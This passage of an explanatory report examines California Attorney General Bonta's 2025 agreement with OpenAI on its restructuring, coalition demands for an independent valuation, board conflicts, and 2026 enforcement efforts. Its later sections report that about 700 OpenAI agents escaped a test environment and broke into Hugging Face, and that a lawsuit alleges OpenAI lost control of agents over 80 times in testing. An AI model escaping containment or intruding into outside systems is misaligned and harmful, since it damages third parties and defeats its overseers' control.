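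Paragraph 22 of the agreement comes closest to the coalition's demand for a valuation. Bonta agreed, "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, not to object to the deal. One of those representations was that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". His office may have examined the numbers closely, but the agreement contains no estimate of what the nonprofit gave up. The same paragraph makes his consent conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, a condition that became important to the coalition in 2026.

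### Whether $130 billion was enough

The agreement left the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of a company worth roughly $500 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued that stake at approximately $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). That is about a third more than the coalition's minimum of $97.4 billion.

The comparison favors OpenAI in one respect, because the company's value rose after Musk's bid. He bid $97.4 billion in February 2025, when the company was reportedly worth about $300 billion, so the bid equaled roughly 32 percent of its value. The same percentage of $500 billion would be about $162 billion. On the other hand, Musk was bidding for everything the nonprofit had, including control, while the nonprofit received its shares and kept a weaker form of control. Neither adjustment is precise, but they show that a fixed minimum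 is of limited use when the company's value is changing this fast.

The $130 billion was also a value on paper. If OpenAI's value fell by just over a quarter, to less than $375 billion, a 26 percent stake would be worth less than the coalition's minimum.

A minimum is not the independent valuation the coalition wanted, which would have established what the nonprofit owned and what it was worth. The hardest part to work out was the nonprofit's right to profits above the investors' caps. Under the old structure, according to press reports from 2023, it had about 2 percent of the equity plus all profits above the caps. It now has 26 percent of the equity and, in place of those profits, only a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion.

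If OpenAI is moderately successful, the nonprofit is much better off with 26 percent than with 2. But if OpenAI makes the enormous profits its leaders have talked about, the old structure would have given the nonprofit everything above the profit caps, while the new one gives it about a quarter of that plus the warrant. Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely such profits are. Not For Private Gain said it could not fully assess the deal because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the existing caps nor the number of shares in the warrant.

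A commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further, saying that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. This is probably too strong. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the transaction, and one of her stated aims was that the nonprofit be treated fairly. But her office's announcement gives no figure from Moelis and does not say whether the bank valued control or the right to profits above the caps, so the public cannot check its findings.

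The other half of the coalition's demand was to put the assets under independent control, which no valuation could have achieved. The directors who oversee the PBC also decide when to sell its shares and what to fund with the proceeds. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society from AI's risks. Not For Private Gain worried that the nonprofit might avoid funding research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models, or might favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. An independent charity with the same money would have less reason to do either.

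Bonta could in principle have sent some or all of the $130 billion to independent charities and left the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI. As Fortune's commentary points out, the nonprofit can sell its ordinary stake and still control the PBC's board, because control comes from the Class N shares. The charities would still have had to use the money for safe and beneficial AI.

### How Bonta and his critics judged the result

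In his 28 October statement, Bonta said his office had conducted "a robust investigation" and negotiated extensively. According to the California Department of Justice, he said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stay in California. Staying in California was not among the petition's demands. The agreement's opening recitals mention OpenAI's jobs, tax revenue and economic impact in the state, so Bonta evidently had interests to weigh that the coalition did not.

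There is a good argument for Bonta's approach. The nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and a committee that can stop the release of a dangerous model serves that purpose more directly than most grants could. Bonta also obtained specific commitments without risking a loss at trial. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told CalMatters that the safety committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, which he considered unusual because the nonprofit was a minority shareholder. But he said much would depend on who sat on the committee and how closely they were tied to OpenAI.

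The coalition's first response was fairly warm. The San Francisco Foundation reported that the coalition commended Bonta for listening and for showing a commitment to addressing conflicts of interest, but still had concerns about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation. Individual members were harsher. Judith Bell told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in a structure that let the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles." Orson Aguilar said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it supposedly oversaw, and that the agreement had not meaningfully changed this.

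The criticism is accurate about the structure, and the safety terms only partly address it. Kolter cannot vote on the PBC's board, but most of the colleagues who appoint and remove the PBC's directors are themselves PBC directors.

Not For Private Gain judged the agreement more favorably in November 2025. It called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, and counted 20 concessions to the two attorneys general. It considered the approval right over safety decisions the most important. It also welcomed the PBC's adoption of OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But the group did not think this promise legally bound the company, because it is not in the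 PBC's certificate of incorporation.

The group found large losses compared with the structure before 2025. The mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now does so only on safety and security, not on matters such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its reserved right to govern any artificial general intelligence that OpenAI built. The group largely agreed with the coalition about the overlapping boards: if the directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the PBC's board would be "effectively meaningless".

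The two groups differed mostly in what they compared the agreement with. Not For Private Gain compared it with a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the coalition compared it with the independent foundations of the 1990s.

### How much the coalition's pressure counted

OpenAI's reference to "civic leaders" is the best direct evidence that the coalition helped to change the plan in May. The phrase probably included the coalition, because ten days later OpenAI's lawyers called the petitioners "the civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition". But the lawyers also used "civic leaders" for people who shared OpenAI's vision, so OpenAI may have meant others as well. NBC News' *OpenAI says nonprofit will retain control of company, bowing to outside pressure* (2025) attributed the change to pressure from civic leaders and former employees. The petition also formally called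 on Bonta to respond, and more than 50 organizations in his state had filed it less than four weeks before OpenAI changed course.

The coalition cannot take sole credit, because others had started earlier. The San Francisco Foundation and its partners wrote in the petition that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns raised "by ourselves and others", but the dates support only the part about others. Bonta's office was questioning OpenAI by 6 December 2024, almost eight weeks before the coalition's first letter, and Jennings had opened her review on 9 October.

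Public Citizen has a better claim than the coalition to have prompted the California inquiry. *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General* (Weissman, 2024) referred to earlier letters of 9 January and 5 March and addressed by name Christopher Lamerdin, the deputy who questioned OpenAI that December. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, was already arguing that a nonprofit that no longer served its purpose should be dissolved and its value transferred to another charity. The coalition gave this remedy much broader support but did not introduce it.

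Jennings's office attributed the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both have an obvious interest in that explanation, but they could also have sued to block the restructuring, which no petitioner could do.

Musk's influence was less direct. Bonta's office refused to let him sue in the state's name, and in June it declined to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). His takeover bid may have mattered more than his attempt to sue. Not For Private Gain cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit over the PBC's board, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. OpenAI was therefore considering a version of its May concession about two months before the petition.

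OpenAI also gave up less in this concession than it appeared to. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, and TIME reported that half of it depended on OpenAI lifting its profit cap and giving shareholders traditional equity by early 2026. OpenAI could meet both conditions while the nonprofit still appointed the board. Transferring the nonprofit's assets to outsiders would have been a bigger concession, because a large block of shares would have gone to owners that OpenAI's directors did not control.

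On control, the coalition was probably one of several groups that made the December plan harder to defend. Its petition had attacked the loss of control, but it was the former employees who asked the attorneys general to preserve that control, and they got a weaker version of what they wanted 18 days after their letter. The coalition's pressure did not win its central demand, the transfer of assets. OpenAI rejected the idea in May 2025, and Bonta did not require it in October. The coalition was still asking him for an independent valuation in May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project.

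The size of the nonprofit's stake is the only financial result that outside pressure may have improved. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. At October's $500 billion valuation, those percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the increase to 26 percent added $35 billion to $85 billion. The coalition demanded full value during those months, but Musk had also put a public price on the assets and Jennings had hired a bank to examine the deal. The available evidence does not show which of them increased the stake.

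## Attempts in 2026 to have the agreement reviewed and enforced

### How Bonta could reopen the agreement

Bonta's consent depended on what OpenAI had told him. In the agreement's preamble, the California Attorney General (2025) described his position as "contingent upon the accuracy" of the documents and information OpenAI supplied during his review. Paragraph 22 required that OpenAI had fully disclosed the material facts and that nothing in its business had changed so much that the information needed updating. In paragraph 28, OpenAI affirms that the information is true in all material respects, and the Attorney General "expressly reserves all rights and waives none."

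The agreement does not specify what happens if one of these conditions fails. The natural reading is that Bonta's promise not to object lapses and he can then challenge the restructuring under his ordinary powers over charities. But OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, so he would have to ask a court to alter a finished transaction. Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court (24), and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent (27). The consent rule probably helps Bonta, because if he reopened the financial terms, OpenAI could not respond by dropping its safety commitments.

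OpenAI's business has changed a great deal since October 2025, but the condition about changes probably covers only the period before the deal closed. Otherwise Bonta's consent would end at the company's next large investment, and nobody could have relied on it. The coalition's better chance was to show that OpenAI had left out a material fact.

The coalition could not take that case to court under the agreement. The only parties to it are the Attorney General and the nonprofit, and no clause lets anyone else enforce it. As in April 2025, the coalition had to persuade Bonta to act.

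### The May 2026 letter and the Musk trial

In January 2026 the coalition planned to press the OpenAI Foundation to diversify its assets in case the value of AI companies collapsed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial that spring, and internal messages and testimony became public. The lawsuit had already affected the coalition, because OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications that might show ties to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

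The coalition wrote to Bonta while the trial was under way. In its press release of 6 May, published by the Economic Security Project, it concluded from the evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible corporate structures partly by what they personally stood to gain. It also said the trial record indicated a lack of accounting for the nonprofit's assets, some of which might have gone to enrich investors. It added that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

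Orson Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" while seeking Bonta's approval. This is the claim that matters under paragraph 22, but he put it conditionally, and the coalition's press release does not identify a withheld fact. A damaging text message would count under that paragraph only if it were material to Bonta's review and OpenAI had kept it from his office. Only Bonta's office and OpenAI could compare the trial exhibits with what OpenAI had handed over.

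The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, and for the nonprofit to receive whatever it was owed, before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked Bonta to evaluate whether the foundation's governance and its record of keeping to the agreement protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

The trial ended later that month without settling any of this. Musk had asked the court to award the nonprofit up to $134 billion in damages, remove Altman and Greg Brockman, and unwind the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury's findings were advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the final decision. Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee story *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the jury rejected the suit because Musk had waited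 too long to file it.

The finding that Musk sued too late did not clear OpenAI of his allegations or limit Bonta, who was not a plaintiff. Bonta could still use the testimony and exhibits. The coalition's claim also differed from Musk's, since it concerned what OpenAI told a regulator in 2025. But the coalition had lost the chance of a court ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, which would have made it much harder for Bonta to leave the agreement as it was. It had also lost the chance that someone else would get the restructuring undone.

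In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). A listing would give the nonprofit's shares a market price, but that price would not show whether the nonprofit had received enough shares for what it gave up, which was the coalition's question. A listing would also make any shortfall harder to correct, because new public shareholders would bear part of the cost. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, called the unresolved question a "potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors".

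Other state officials also worried about the listing, but mostly on behalf of investors. A group of attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize it, partly because state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares through pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. The 42 attorneys general in Stan's report were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection, and neither effort addressed the value of the charity's stake.

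### The Cerebras letter

On 26 May the coalition sent Bonta a second letter, about OpenAI's contract to buy computing capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. Cerebras had disclosed in filings for a stock market listing that Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo were investors. According to Russell, the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, to compel OpenAI to produce documents, and to confirm that OpenAI's structure provided strong enough oversight. Russell's story includes no reply from OpenAI.

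The coalition relied on section 5233 of the Corporations Code, which covers transactions between a charity and a business in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. Such a deal can stand if the other directors knew of the interest, found the deal fair and approved it. If they did not, the Attorney General can challenge it. The coalition's argument therefore depends more on how the board handled the investors' stakes than on the size of those stakes.

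Applying the section presents some difficulties. It covers directors, so of the four investors only Altman and D'Angelo clearly count. It was written for California charities, while OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The buyer also appears to have been OpenAI's business, not the nonprofit itself. The coalition could answer that the nonprofit controls the business and that an indirect conflict harms the nonprofit's assets just as much, but Bonta would have had to win that argument first.

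The dates also make the contract weak evidence that OpenAI misled Bonta. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it about two months after the agreement. OpenAI could not have disclosed a contract it had not yet signed, though it could have disclosed the investments and any negotiations that had begun. The contract is more relevant to paragraph 16, in which OpenAI promised "robust" conflict of interest policies. If the board approved the purchase without properly handling its chief executive's stake in the seller, OpenAI broke that promise.

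### The report card and the first year of compliance

The report card appears to be the coalition's own work, since its text refers to the May letter to Bonta as one that "we wrote". It says OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" on nonprofit control but not the intent. On safety, it says OpenAI removed safety from its mission and "has dismantled safety teams since". Checked against the agreement, the finding on control is well supported, but the finding on safety mostly is not, even though OpenAI had a bad year on safety.

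OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that board alone. The coalition accepted that this met the requirement but complained that it came at the last minute and looked like public relations. But Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline, and his expertise suits a board whose strongest remaining powers concern safety.

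The coalition could have made a stricter argument from paragraph 14, which calls for a "current" director. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, then one of the directors on both boards should have left the PBC's board, and appointing a newcomer did not satisfy the paragraph. It is at least as natural to read it as requiring only that the person be a director when the deadline arrives. The choice of reading makes a practical difference because most of the nonprofit's directors also oversee the company. OpenAI added two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July, so the overlap is now nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, compared with about seven of eight in October 2025.

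The charge about the mission is weaker. In paragraph 3, OpenAI promised to keep the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, but the coalition's complaint is about a different text, the "mission-statement language" that OpenAI changed during the restructuring. In a review published in September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no change to the mission since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant. The agreement also does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team. According to the report card, the four team closures took place over "roughly two years", so they cannot all have come after the agreement, which was one year old.

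The coalition also wrote that the foundation must properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee. Paragraph 13, however, places that duty on the PBC, which must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the company may have refused to provide them, or the nonprofit may never have asked.

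Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, whose main achievement was to give the nonprofit the final say on safety.

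The group's review is more careful than the report card. The group rated OpenAI on 20 commitments and found it compliant on five, presumably compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three: the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to provide resources, and the independence of the PBC's directors. The other four, including the PBC's first annual public report on its mission, were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The best evidence in OpenAI's favor came from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model's release and had met no resistance.

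Most of the evidence against OpenAI came from July 2026, when about 700 of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". This was a serious failure of oversight, but it is less clearly a breach of the rule on directors, which limits what they may consider and does not guarantee good decisions. Proving a breach would require evidence that directors put money ahead of safety, or at least considered money, and the group could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

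### The foundation's grants

In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits, compared with $7.5 million in all of 2024. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the total "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that one recipient, PICO California, was a member of the coalition. PICO California was to receive $450,000 and said it would stay in the campaign.

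In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September, so the planned spending was about half of one percent of that. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent, or roughly $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so that rule does not apply to it, and the agreement sets no minimum.

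The percentage is low partly because the foundation holds nearly all its assets in one unlisted company, so spending $10 billion a year would require selling shares. This is also the best argument for the coalition's request that the foundation diversify. Not For Private Gain approved of the areas the foundation had chosen and several of its hires, but raised the concern that the foundation might pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. In June, for example, the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute corporate funds.

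### Bonta's response and the November 2026 lawsuit

Bonta did not publicly announce a valuation or a review of the agreement after either letter. In September, his office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and it served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

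California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

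The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, court orders to stop them, and, according to Xinhua, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

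Neither law depends on the 2025 agreement, and Bonta does not mention the agreement in the complaint's introduction or list charity law among the grounds on its first page. He had good reasons for this approach, since the Unfair Competition Law lets him seek penalties for misleading statements without proving what OpenAI's directors were thinking, as he might have to under the agreement's safety terms. Paragraph 23 also preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so he gave up nothing by leaving the agreement out.

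The suit could still help the coalition. Bonta alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", and if he proves that this culture extended to the directors, he will also have much of what he needs for a case under the agreement. The stonewalling allegation is relevant to paragraph 18, in which OpenAI promised to give his office "timely information about its operations". But it concerns incidents in 2026, so it is not evidence that OpenAI withheld anything in 2025.

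Bonta is asking for safer testing, so success would not bring the coalition an independent board or a valuation. Because the foundation is a defendant, some of the penalties might even come from the charitable assets the coalition wants to protect.

OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).
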